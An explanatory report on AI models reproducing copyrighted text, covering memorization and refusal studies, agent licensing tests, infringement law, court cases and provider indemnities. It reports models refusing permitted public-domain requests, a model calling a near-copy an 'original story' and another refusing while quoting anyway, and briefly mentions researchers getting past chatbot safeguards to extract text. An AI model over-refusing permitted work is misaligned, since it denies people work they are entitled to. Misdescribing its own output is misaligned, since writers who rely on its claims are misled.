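That training produced errors in both directions. In a sample of answers that Mueller and colleagues labelled by hand, about 7% of GPT-4's answers about copyrighted books contained a long match, and GPT-4 refused 18–19% of the requests for public-domain text. GPT-3.5 reproduced copyrighted text at length in only 1% of answers, but it refused at least 35% of the requests for public-domain books. A model that refuses almost everything will rarely copy a protected passage, even if it can't tell which passages are protected.

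The test was also easier than the task a model faces when drafting an article. Nearly all the prompts named the book or its author, or quoted its opening, and the books were famous. When a model reproduces a memorized paragraph in an article about gardening, the prompt doesn't include the source's title, and the source may be an obscure magazine.

### Notices and licence records often have little effect

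Other researchers gave models the missing copyright information directly. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) built 43,200 requests around excerpts of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. Each excerpt appeared with its original copyright notice, with the words "All Rights Reserved", or with no notice. The researchers asked six models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text.

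Five of the six models behaved almost the same whatever the notice. GPT-4 Turbo copied less when the notice was more detailed. It refused 53% of requests to repeat a text, 19% to translate one, 5% to extract part of one, and none to paraphrase one. Llama 3 70B refused 22% of requests to repeat a text, and the other four models refused 11% or fewer.

These figures don't measure how often the models broke the law, because the researchers treated every such request as potentially infringing. That included a request to pull out the third sentence of a paragraph, which a student or editor might have good reason to make. Some users will also own the text or have permission to use it. A more useful result is that most of the models made little use of a copyright notice even when it was in their input.

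The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old, but later tests found similar problems. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models images of protected text and made the same four types of request, 50,000 in all. Without a copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of the requests to repeat the text and 95% of those to translate it, but only 8% of those to paraphrase it. The texts were equally protected in each case, so GPT-4o's refusals depended largely on the type of request. Gemini 2.0 refused about 1% or less of each type.

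Adding the original notice as text raised the average refusal rate from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o, from 7% to 28% for Claude 3.7, and from under 1% to about 4% for Gemini 2.0. Notices had therefore begun to affect some commercial models more, though unevenly.

The most recent test, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), covers agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In the test, 11 models had to choose a picture for a website, a piece of merchandise or a presentation. Half of the 200 pictures were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half were similar-looking commercial stock photographs. The agent could open a record of each file's copyright status. The test used images, but choosing a published paragraph from a folder would raise the same problem.

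When the instructions didn't mention copyright, Claude 4.5 Opus chose a copyrighted picture in about 38% of the trials and GPT-5.2 in about 40%. Picking at random would have given about 50%. The 176 human participants did only slightly better, at 36%. An instruction to respect intellectual property reduced the rate to about 11% for Claude and 13% for GPT-5.2, and to between 0% and 7% for humans, depending on the task. The agents could therefore use the records but often didn't unless the instructions drew attention to copyright. Even a hurried request that told the agent not to worry about licences roughly halved Claude's rate, possibly because it mentioned licences at all.

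Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the wrong choices and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the record. In about 25 others, the agent had opened the record but chose the picture anyway. Some of these agents had lost track of which pictures were restricted, and others assumed that the user must already have the rights to a file in the project folder. In a real office that assumption would often be correct. The researchers had themselves licensed the stock photographs, and a picture's copyright notice is the same whether or not the customer has paid.

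### Asking the model whether it copied

A model's answer to "Did you copy this?" is weak evidence, because the model produces it in the same way as the draft. It predicts a suitable reply from the conversation, without searching the training data or consulting a record of what it memorized. The answer is more useful for retrieved text, because the original page may still be in the prompt, where the model can compare it with the draft.

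None of these studies scored models' answers to that exact question, but they recorded related failures. In a small sample that Mueller and colleagues examined in more detail, about 3% of GPT-4's answers contained a refusal to reproduce a copyrighted text, followed by a long passage from it. GPT-4 also sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book but wrongly described the book as protected in the same answer. Other models, most of all OpenGPT-X, often invented passages and presented them as the book's original text. A model's statement that it is or isn't quoting can therefore be wrong in either case.

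Xu, Li and colleagues describe a model that declined to repeat a text that might be copyrighted and offered to write "an original story" instead. The story scored more than 0.8 on a 0-to-1 measure of wording shared with the source. The researchers classify this as a false alarm because the model hadn't done what the user asked. But a writer who trusted the word "original" could have published much of the source text.

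The writer can ask the model whether a passage was copied and look for it in any book named in the answer, but still needs to search if the answer is no.

### How far knowledge, search and training can help

Models can often give the author and date of a famous novel, and GPT-4's results show that developers can use such information to reduce copying. This helps most with heavily copied works, which are also the ones that models are most likely to memorize. It helps much less when a sentence circulates without its author's name or comes from a little-known article. Even for Hemingway, determining copyright status would require information about a renewal in 1980 and a Canadian rule that no longer applies to new cases, and someone would have to tell the model where the text will appear.

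Search tools can supply many of these facts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues added a tool that looked for copyright notices, searched the web for a text's source and copyright status, and warned the model about risky requests. With the tool, Claude 3.7's average refusal rate for text without a notice rose from 7% to 64%. In a small check with unprotected text, the models with the tool refused nothing. The researchers report that models with extra training in copyright awareness tended to refuse any material, because they still couldn't determine its current copyright status.

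A lookup works only if the system performs it and finds the right record. Copyright-Bench shows that agents may skip a record even when it is in the same folder. Giving some agents web search made their choices worse in several of the tests, perhaps because it distracted them from the local records. A search of public pages also can't find a private contract. Before the system can look up a passage it wrote from memory, it must recognize that the passage may come from somewhere else, which means comparing the draft with published text.

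Developers could also train models to keep track of sources. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary models may answer a question correctly and still invent the citation. They tested a two-stage remedy. The model first learns, during additional training on a collection of documents, to associate facts with each document's permanent identifier. It then learns to cite these identifiers in its answers without looking anything up.

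The simpler version of the first stage adds the identifier to the end of each document. The other version also trains the model on computer-generated texts that restate the facts in many ways. These texts train the model to produce a document's facts from its identifier and the identifier from the facts.

This could restore part of the link that ordinary training loses. But it connects facts to documents, while copyright protects wording. A correct citation shows where a fact appears, but the sentence stating that fact may be new, copied from that document, or copied from another one. The identifier may also belong to a web page that quoted the passage without permission. Tools that trace a finished answer back to the training text check wording more directly, but they don't determine the legal status of any copy they find.

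A publisher could give the model a list of the works it has licensed, with the countries and uses that each contract covers. The model could then check whether the publisher has permission to use a passage from those works, and the answer would be as reliable as the list. For a passage from any other work, someone would still need to identify the source and establish its copyright status.

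## When a repeated passage infringes

A passage from a protected work can appear in a draft without infringing copyright. A court will find infringement only if the matched wording is protected expression, someone copied it rather than writing it independently, the copy takes enough of the work, and no exception permits the use.

Most of the rulings discussed here come from early stages of lawsuits against providers, but the same tests apply to a newspaper or blogger who prints a model's answer. American courts have so far ruled differently in different cases on the separate question of whether training on copyrighted works is lawful.

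### Is the wording protected?

In the United States, the claimant must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original parts of the work. In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, Judge McMahon (2025) applied this rule to a suit by 14 news publishers against the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere is free to republish the facts in the publishers' articles, so McMahon considered only what was original in how the articles present them.

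Some sentences get no copyright protection because there are so few ways to state the fact they contain. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level" appears in many books, and protecting the wording would in effect give one author control of the fact. The claimant also may not own the matching words. A newspaper that quotes a minister's speech can't normally sue someone for repeating the minister's sentences.

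European courts ask whether the wording expresses the "author's own intellectual creation", meaning that the author made free and creative choices. The best-known ruling on short extracts is *Infopaq*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in 2009. Infopaq was a Danish company that monitored newspapers for its customers. Its software scanned articles, searched them for a keyword, and printed each hit with the five words on either side, 11 words in all.

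The Court held that nobody owns single words, but that an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. An 11-word extract could therefore reproduce part of an article if those words expressed the author's own creation. The Court left it to the Danish courts to decide whether they did. It also pointed out that a service printing many extracts from one article may give its customer much longer stretches of the text.

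Under *Infopaq*, a European publisher can't dismiss a distinctive match merely because it is short. But copying 11 words doesn't always infringe. Eleven words of English are about 65 characters, only a little longer than the shortest matches that Aerni and colleagues counted in ordinary answers, and many of those were stock phrases.

### Was it copied?

Two people who independently write the same sentence do not infringe each other's copyright. Claimants rarely have direct proof of copying, so American courts also let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts have similarities that coincidence would not easily explain.

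Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying. If a draft repeats an article's misspelling of a village and its wrong date for a flood, the writer or the model probably used that article. Neither mistake is protected expression, so the claimant must still show that the draft took enough of the article's protected wording to infringe.

Plaintiffs can often easily allege that a provider had access to their work. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss a claim by book authors that ChatGPT's answers infringed their copyright. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein found it sufficient on this point for the authors to allege that OpenAI had access to their books and that the answers were based on them.

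Retrieval can leave more direct evidence. The Under the Hood feature in Cohere's Command model shows users the documents used for an answer. The publishers allege that it displays full copies of their articles, including some paywalled ones.

The length of a match is often the best evidence that a model has reproduced memorized text. But even a long match with a magazine article doesn't prove that the draft's wording came from that article, because both may contain wording from the same press release. In that case, the magazine has no claim to the shared words.

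### Was enough taken?

To decide whether a repeated passage infringes, American courts apply a test called substantial similarity. In the standard version, the court asks whether an ordinary reader would overlook the differences and conclude that one text came from the other. If a work, such as a news article, mixes protected and unprotected material, the court uses a "more discerning" version that compares only the protected elements. It considers both how much the defendant copied and how important the copied parts are.

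Cohere argued for a test based more on the percentage copied. It cited *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline*, a 1999 appeals court ruling about English abstracts of Japanese news articles. Cohere read the ruling to mean that copying about 20% of an article generally doesn't infringe, while copying well over half usually does. McMahon rejected this argument because the appeals court had expressly declined to make 20% a safe share. The appeals court had written, "It is not possible to determine infringement through a simple word count."

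Copying a much smaller share of a work can also infringe. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed at least 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's memoir, roughly 0.15% of a manuscript of about 200,000 words. The magazine had chosen some of the most important passages, about Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. The memoir was also still unpublished, which counted heavily against the magazine, so the ruling doesn't make every 300-word quotation unlawful.

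European law has no safe number of words either. Under *Infopaq*, the test is whether the copied part is itself creative, so taking only a tiny share of a long book is not a defence. Some publishers let authors quote up to a set number of words without asking permission. These limits are house rules or contract terms and don't bind a court in a dispute with someone else.

### Paraphrases and summaries

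A text can infringe without repeating a sentence exactly. Suppose a newspaper report contains this invented sentence: "By the time the ferry's lights went out, half the town had gathered on the quay with blankets and flasks of tea." A model might produce either of these versions:

- "The ferry lost power, and many residents came to the harbour to help."
- "When the lights of the ferry failed, half the town was already on the quay with flasks of tea and blankets."

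The shorter version reports the facts in new words, while the longer one keeps the reporter's details, their order and most of the phrasing. One sentence like the longer version might not be enough for a successful lawsuit, but an article that follows another this closely throughout could be. In *Nihon*, the appeals court looked for differences in arrangement, sentence structure and phrasing when it decided whether a text had taken only the facts.

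The publishers that sued Cohere called some of Command's answers "substitutive summaries", meaning that people could read them instead of the article. They submitted 75 examples, alleging that 50 included word-for-word copying and the other 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. In one example, a user typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", and Command allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

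Judge McMahon refused to dismiss the claim in November 2025. Her ruling gives little guidance on summaries that use new wording, because at least some of the summaries in the case contained whole paragraphs of the originals. Judge Stein had reached the opposite result in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, where the disputed summaries covered only unprotected elements of news articles and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

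A summary of fiction can infringe more easily, because an author invents the events as well as the words. In the authors' case, Stein examined ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*. The summary left out some plot twists, but Stein described it as an attempt at "abridgment or condensation of some of the central copyrightable elements", namely the setting, plot and characters, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, and reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel.

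The federal appeals court in New York had applied the same principle in 1993, when it ruled against a guidebook that retold episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail. The level of detail matters because a one-sentence description of a novel conveys little more than its theme. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), Stein noted that most of the authors' other examples were much less detailed than the two he discussed in his ruling, and he did not rule on them individually.

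A writer who asks a model for a long chapter-by-chapter summary of a recent novel may therefore get an infringing text even if a search for copied wording finds nothing. Taken alone, Stein's reasoning could also cover detailed plot summaries in encyclopedias and study guides, whose publishers would then have to rely on fair use. Stein expressly left the question of fair use open.

These rulings decide motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The publishers and authors still have to prove their cases, so none of these rulings is a final decision that a chatbot's summary infringes.

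### Does an exception apply?

The exceptions for quotation usually don't cover unnoticed copying. Under EU law, a person who quotes must normally name the source, have a purpose such as criticism or review, and take no more than that purpose requires. In *Pelham* (2019), a dispute over a two-second music sample, the Court of Justice added that a use is not a quotation if the audience can't identify the work it comes from. A paragraph that a model has copied into an article without quotation marks or attribution will usually fail that requirement.

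Fair dealing in Britain and Canada poses a similar problem. A writer who relies on it for criticism, review or news reporting generally has to credit the source, and can't easily claim to have criticized a passage without knowing it was there.

Fair use in the United States is more flexible, since it doesn't always require credit. But suppose a commercial health website publishes an article on sleep that includes 150 words from a magazine's article on the same subject, without commenting on them. The factual subject helps the website a little, and the amount copied may be modest. Even so, the case for fair use would be weak, because both articles have the same purpose and, if the passage contains the magazine's main advice, some readers will have no reason to visit the magazine.

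The result could be different if the writer finds the match before publication. A review that quotes the same two sentences, names the magazine and explains why its advice is wrong has a much better claim to any of these exceptions, because the writer has a reason to use the magazine's words.

Stein may rule on fair use in the New York cases without a trial, because the defendants have moved for summary judgment. The motions were still pending in late October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing them. The brief mainly disputes that training is fair use. Even if Stein rules that training is fair use, some copied passages in answers could still be unlawful.

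### *Like Company v Google*

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns chatbot answers based on retrieved news articles. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google Ireland in a Budapest court over answers from the Gemini chatbot, previously called Bard. It claims Google infringed its rights continuously between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies.

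Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, an EU right separate from copyright that lets news publishers control certain online uses of their publications. It does not claim copyright in the articles.

Its main example is an article of 21 July 2023 about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Gemini to summarize the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also reported that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article mentioned neither the pool nor the critics. The figures are also inconsistent, because a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

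On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion on the case. An Advocate General independently advises the Court's judges on how to decide a case. Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. The opinion therefore focuses on what happens when a chatbot fetches an article and uses it in an answer.

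Szpunar starts from the principle that the press publishers' right protects an article's particular form of expression but not the facts it reports. The right is meant to protect publishers' investment without giving them a monopoly on the news, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish-language press release *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) treats the copying involved in fetching an article separately from any copying in the answer. He explains that fetching may involve technical copies, whose lawfulness depends on the circumstances. They can infringe if the chatbot bypassed an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, to reach the article.

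A chatbot's answer can infringe if it recognizably reuses so much of an article's expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only reports the article's facts does not meet this test. If a chatbot's answers systematically reuse expression in this way, the provider will generally also infringe the publisher's right to make the article available to the public.

According to Rijo's account, paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly agree to let chatbots reuse them.

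Like Company's own example probably fails the test. The article had no paywall, and many details in Gemini's summary were invented, so they can't have been copied from the article. A false summary may still harm a publisher, but that is a separate complaint from copying.

The test is less helpful for deciding whether a short copied passage infringes copyright. Two distinctive sentences from a long report would rarely make reading the report unnecessary, so they might not infringe the press publishers' right as Szpunar interprets it. But they could still infringe the journalist's copyright under *Infopaq*, so the fact that readers still need the original is not a general defence.

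In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. Schrepel mainly objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found to be true. This objection concerns the opinion's economic reasoning and doesn't undermine the distinction between facts and expression.

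The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began their deliberations after receiving it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. Once the Court rules, the Budapest court will have to apply the Court's interpretation to the facts.

### *ANI v OpenAI*

In July 2026, the Delhi High Court considered chatbot answers when deciding what should happen while a lawsuit continues. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its material to train and operate ChatGPT. ANI asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from storing, reproducing, publishing or otherwise using that material.

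Justice Amit Bansal refused the order because he found that it would not be in the public interest and could cause irreparable harm to OpenAI, Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports. He also held that storing ANI's published news for training did not, at that stage, appear to infringe copyright. Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026) lists whether ChatGPT's outputs infringe among the questions the ruling addressed.

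The court refused to temporarily ban ChatGPT from reproducing ANI's reports. But the refusal is weak support for a publisher who wants to print a ChatGPT answer that reproduces one. Much of the reasoning concerns the harm an order would do to OpenAI and the development of AI, and a court would not weigh the same harm in a dispute over one copied article.

ANI has appealed. It argues that Indian law allows only the specific exceptions listed in section 52 of the Copyright Act, not a broad defence like American fair use. It also argues that the exception for private or personal use, including research, doesn't cover large-scale commercial exploitation. Two judges asked OpenAI to respond and scheduled a further hearing for 5 December 2026.

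### Other rights in the same passage

A passage that raises no copyright problem can still fall under another right, such as the EU press publishers' right. That right lasts two years, counted from the start of the year after publication. It covers online use by providers of internet services, not printing a passage in a book. It doesn't cover "individual words or very short extracts" (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but EU law doesn't set a word limit for "very short".

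Moral rights protect an author's personal connection to a work. They typically include the right to be named and the right to object to changes that would harm the author's reputation. A near-verbatim passage that adds an offensive remark to a poet's lines could therefore violate the poet's moral rights, even if the copying itself is allowed. In France, moral rights don't expire, so a publisher there should credit even an author whose work is in the public domain. American law gives writers much weaker moral rights.

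The EU's database right can protect a collection of facts that copyright does not. It belongs to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, and generally lasts 15 years. Publishing one opening time from a museum guide is unlikely to infringe the right. But if a model reproduces most of the guide's listings, publishing the output may infringe it even if every description is new. The maker normally has to be based in the EU, and the United States has no equivalent right.

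American law also restricts removing copyright management information, which includes an author's name, a work's title and its copyright notice. In December 2025, Judge Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a claim that OpenAI had distributed copies of the publisher's articles without this information. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only displays text and does not distribute it. Stein was not persuaded at this early stage, partly because Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI purports in its terms of use to give users ownership of ChatGPT's answers.

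Besides the missing name, this claim requires proof that the defendant knew someone had removed the information without permission, and knew or had reason to know that distributing the copy would help or conceal an infringement. A blogger who unknowingly prints a copied paragraph probably lacks that knowledge, but one who finds the original article, sees its byline and publishes the paragraph without the byline has a much weaker defense.

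## Who answers for an infringing passage

The model provider, the writer and the publisher can all be liable for the same infringing passage. A rights holder can sue any or all of them, and winning against one doesn't release the others from liability.

The claim against the publisher is usually the simplest, because nobody disputes who printed the text or put it online. The claim against the writer is similar, because saving protected text in a draft and sending it to an editor also makes copies. The model provider's liability is harder to settle, because a model produces text only when somebody prompts it, and a court has to decide whether the provider or the user made the copy.

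Under American law, anyone who makes or distributes an infringing copy infringes directly. A company can be secondarily liable for someone else's infringement if it knowingly contributes to it, or if it profits from it and could have stopped it.

### Not knowing is rarely a defence

In the United States, direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. A magazine that prints a copied paragraph is liable even if its editor believed the model's text was original.

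Ignorance can reduce the damages, however. An American copyright owner can claim either actual losses and the infringer's profits or statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it didn't know it was infringing and had no reason to think so.

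These amounts apply to each work, not each copy. A magazine that prints a passage from one essay in 40,000 copies faces one award. An anthology with passages from ten separate works faces ten awards, which total at least $7,500 at the ordinary minimum.

The owner of copied web text can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Many bloggers never register their work, so they would have to prove an actual loss, which may be no more than a modest licence fee. The reduction for innocent infringers is normally unavailable if the defendant had access to a published copy with a copyright notice. It is unclear how this rule applies when the writer saw the text only in a model's answer, without the notice.

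A publisher that knew it was printing a model's answer and didn't check the text for copied passages may also struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect infringement.

In Germany, a rights holder can get an order against further publication without showing fault, but can get damages only if the infringer acted intentionally or negligently. In Britain, a defendant who had no reason to believe the work was in copyright doesn't owe damages, though the owner can still seek other remedies.

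### *GEMA v OpenAI*

On 11 November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, as ChatGPT's provider, responsible for the chatbot's answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. It had obtained the lyrics from ChatGPT, some exactly and some slightly altered, with simple prompts such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos".

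The court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the models' weights and in ChatGPT's answers. It compared the answers with the originals and inferred that the models had memorized the lyrics, without knowing exactly what was in the training data. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together probable words and doesn't always give the same answer. The court rejected this because the models could still produce recognizable lyrics. It also held that the exception for text and data mining covers compiling the training data but not storing the lyrics in the weights.

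OpenAI was liable for the answers because it controlled the process that produced them. The court accepted that control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but simple prompts didn't do that. Wanting protected text evidently isn't enough to count as provocation, since someone who asks for the chorus of a named song wants the lyrics. Getting around a model's safeguards, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, is more likely to count. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Szpunar likewise treats the provider as responsible for chatbot answers that substantially reuse a publisher's expression.

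The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose how widely it had used the lyrics and how much revenue they had brought in. OpenAI must pay damages too, but the court left the amount to later proceedings, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court rejected one claim, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

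The judgment doesn't protect people who publish ChatGPT's answers. GEMA sued only OpenAI, so the court didn't have to decide what a user would owe for printing the lyrics. The law firm CMS warns in *GEMA vs. OpenAI* that a user who publishes such text unchecked may face an injunction or a claim for damages. Meese reports that GEMA also wants licence fees when users make outputs available to the public.

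Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news report on the same Munich court's ruling for GEMA against the music generator Suno.

### *Concord v Anthropic*

A US court is considering whether a chatbot's users, rather than its provider, cause it to output lyrics. Universal, Concord and ABKCO are among the music publishers suing Anthropic in California over the lyrics to 499 songs. In March 2026, they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics, both in training Claude and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors is a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

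Anthropic replied in April with its own motion, which PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarizes. The company argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that it has long used safeguards against reproducing lyrics and has since strengthened them.

Anthropic's argument relies on volition, the American requirement that a direct infringer's own conduct cause the copying. A copy shop that lets customers operate its machines isn't normally a direct infringer when one of them copies a novel. The argument is strongest when a user asks for the words of a particular song. It is much weaker when someone asks for a new poem and gets a verse of an existing one, because the user neither chose the protected text nor knew it was coming.

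Anthropic also says that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts that produced lyrics. A copyright owner can't easily complain about a copy that its own investigator requested. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that Lee left this question open when she dismissed an earlier version of the secondary-liability claim. That version alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. Lee let amended claims go ahead in October 2025, but the publishers moved to drop them in April 2026. They now rely on the claim that Anthropic itself infringed, so the dispute over volition matters more.

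In August, the publishers responded that Anthropic's safeguards show that it controls Claude's output and therefore acts with volition, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). This resembles the Munich court's reasoning but fits less easily into American law, where the ability to prevent copying is normally part of the test for secondary liability and doesn't by itself show who made the copy. A better argument for the publishers may be that Anthropic chose the training data, trained the model and runs the software that writes each answer, whereas a copy shop has no say in which books its customers bring in.

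Lee held two hearings on the motions in October 2026. On 21 October, she seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might also qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But on 30 October she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling on these motions was known by early December.

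The publishers have a second suit against Anthropic, covering more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November the court dismissed claims against the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them. The rest of the suit against the company probably continues, because Anthropic's motion had challenged only the claims about Claude's outputs and about copyright management information.

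If Anthropic wins its argument on volition, the writer who prompted the model becomes the direct infringer. If it loses, the provider is liable for generating the answer, but the writer and publisher are still liable for copying and publishing it.

### When the weights themselves are a copy

A provider could also be liable for memorized text that no user ever sees. American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. If weights containing a memorized novel meet that definition, making the model infringes the novel's copyright unless a defence such as fair use applies.

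Lemley and Cooper report that, as of mid-2026, no American court had decided whether a model can itself be an infringing copy of the works it was trained on. An English court ruled in 2025 that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, while a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT. The two courts considered different models and different evidence, so they could both be right about the facts.

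Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will say that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They compare a model with a compressed music file and with Microsoft Word. The music file doesn't look like the song, but a computer can reliably recreate the song from it, so it is a copy. Word can produce every *Harry Potter* novel, but only if the user types in the whole text, so nobody would say that Word contains the novels.

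By this standard, they think a court would probably find that the weights of Llama 3.1 70B contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book. They see no sign of a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they couldn't extract from the same model even after thousands of attempts.

Works that a model reproduces only occasionally are the hardest to classify. Suppose a model reproduces a passage once in 1,000 attempts and writes something else every other time. Nobody would say that the other 999 answers were already stored in the model. Lemley and Cooper argue that a court would therefore probably treat the copied passage the same way, as text the model creates when it answers. In their view, the model contains what it needs to produce a copy but doesn't contain the copy itself.

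They recognize a difficulty with this argument. Even a passage with a probability of 0.1% may be far more probable than any alternative, so software that searches for the most probable continuation, instead of picking at random, could find the passage every time. The legal status of the same weights could therefore depend on the extraction method, and could change as researchers develop better methods.

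*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues against using extraction as proof of a copy, because the user starts the process, chooses a specific prompt and may supply much of the information needed. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether the weights contain it. Their argument is stronger on this technical point, because the same extraction tests recover almost nothing from books published after a model's training. But it doesn't settle whether the law should treat memorized text as a copy, and Lemley and Cooper themselves would prefer a rule that covers only infringing output.

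When a publisher downloads an open-weight model to run on its own computers, it duplicates the weights. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the publisher makes another copy of the novel before anyone writes a prompt. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet doesn't duplicate the weights, so they avoid this risk.

Even if the weights contain a copy, the provider or publisher may not be liable. A court could find that training and storage are fair use, or that a copy nobody can practically retrieve is too trivial to count as infringement. If these defences fail, the copyright owner could ask the court to award damages and order the model destroyed. Removing one book from a trained model is very difficult and may be impossible.

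### What providers promise in their contracts

The contract between a provider and its customer can determine who pays, but it can't prevent a rights holder from suing either of them. An ownership clause is not permission to publish, though it is often mistaken for it. OpenAI's terms, for example, transfer to the user whatever rights OpenAI has in an answer. OpenAI has no rights in a paragraph that belongs to a newspaper, so the user gets none. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that text written by AI may fall outside copyright, so OpenAI may also have few rights to transfer in the rest of the answer.

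Some providers also offer an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer against a claim and pay the resulting damages or settlement. Providers revise their terms often, so a publisher needs to check the version that applied when the model wrote the answer. The standard terms in force in 2025 compare as follows:

| Provider | Who owns the output | Consumer accounts | Who gets a copyright indemnity |
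|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user, as far as OpenAI has rights to transfer | No warranty against infringement; other users may get similar text | Customers of the API and ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Anthropic | The user, as far as Anthropic has rights to transfer | Service provided "as is" | Paying customers under its commercial terms |
| Google | Google doesn't claim ownership | No general warranty | Customers of certain paid Cloud and Workspace services |

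None of the three companies indemnifies people with free accounts, and paying for an ordinary personal subscription generally doesn't change that. A freelancer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may therefore have no more protection against a copyright claim than someone who uses it for free.

Customers who do have an indemnity can lose it in several ways:

- **They should have expected infringement.** All three providers exclude output that the customer knew or should have known was likely to infringe. Asking for the text of a famous novel or song could easily fall under this exclusion.
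- **They disabled or ignored safeguards.** OpenAI and Google exclude claims if the customer turned off or disregarded filters or source citations. Microsoft makes similar demands of its commercial customers and, for some services, requires them to switch on a detector for protected text.
- **They supplied the text.** A customer who pastes in an article without the right to use it generally can't make the provider pay for the resulting copy.
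- **They changed the output.** Google covers only unmodified output, and OpenAI excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with other products. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes.
- **They continued after a complaint.** Google doesn't cover output that the customer uses after receiving notice of an infringement claim.

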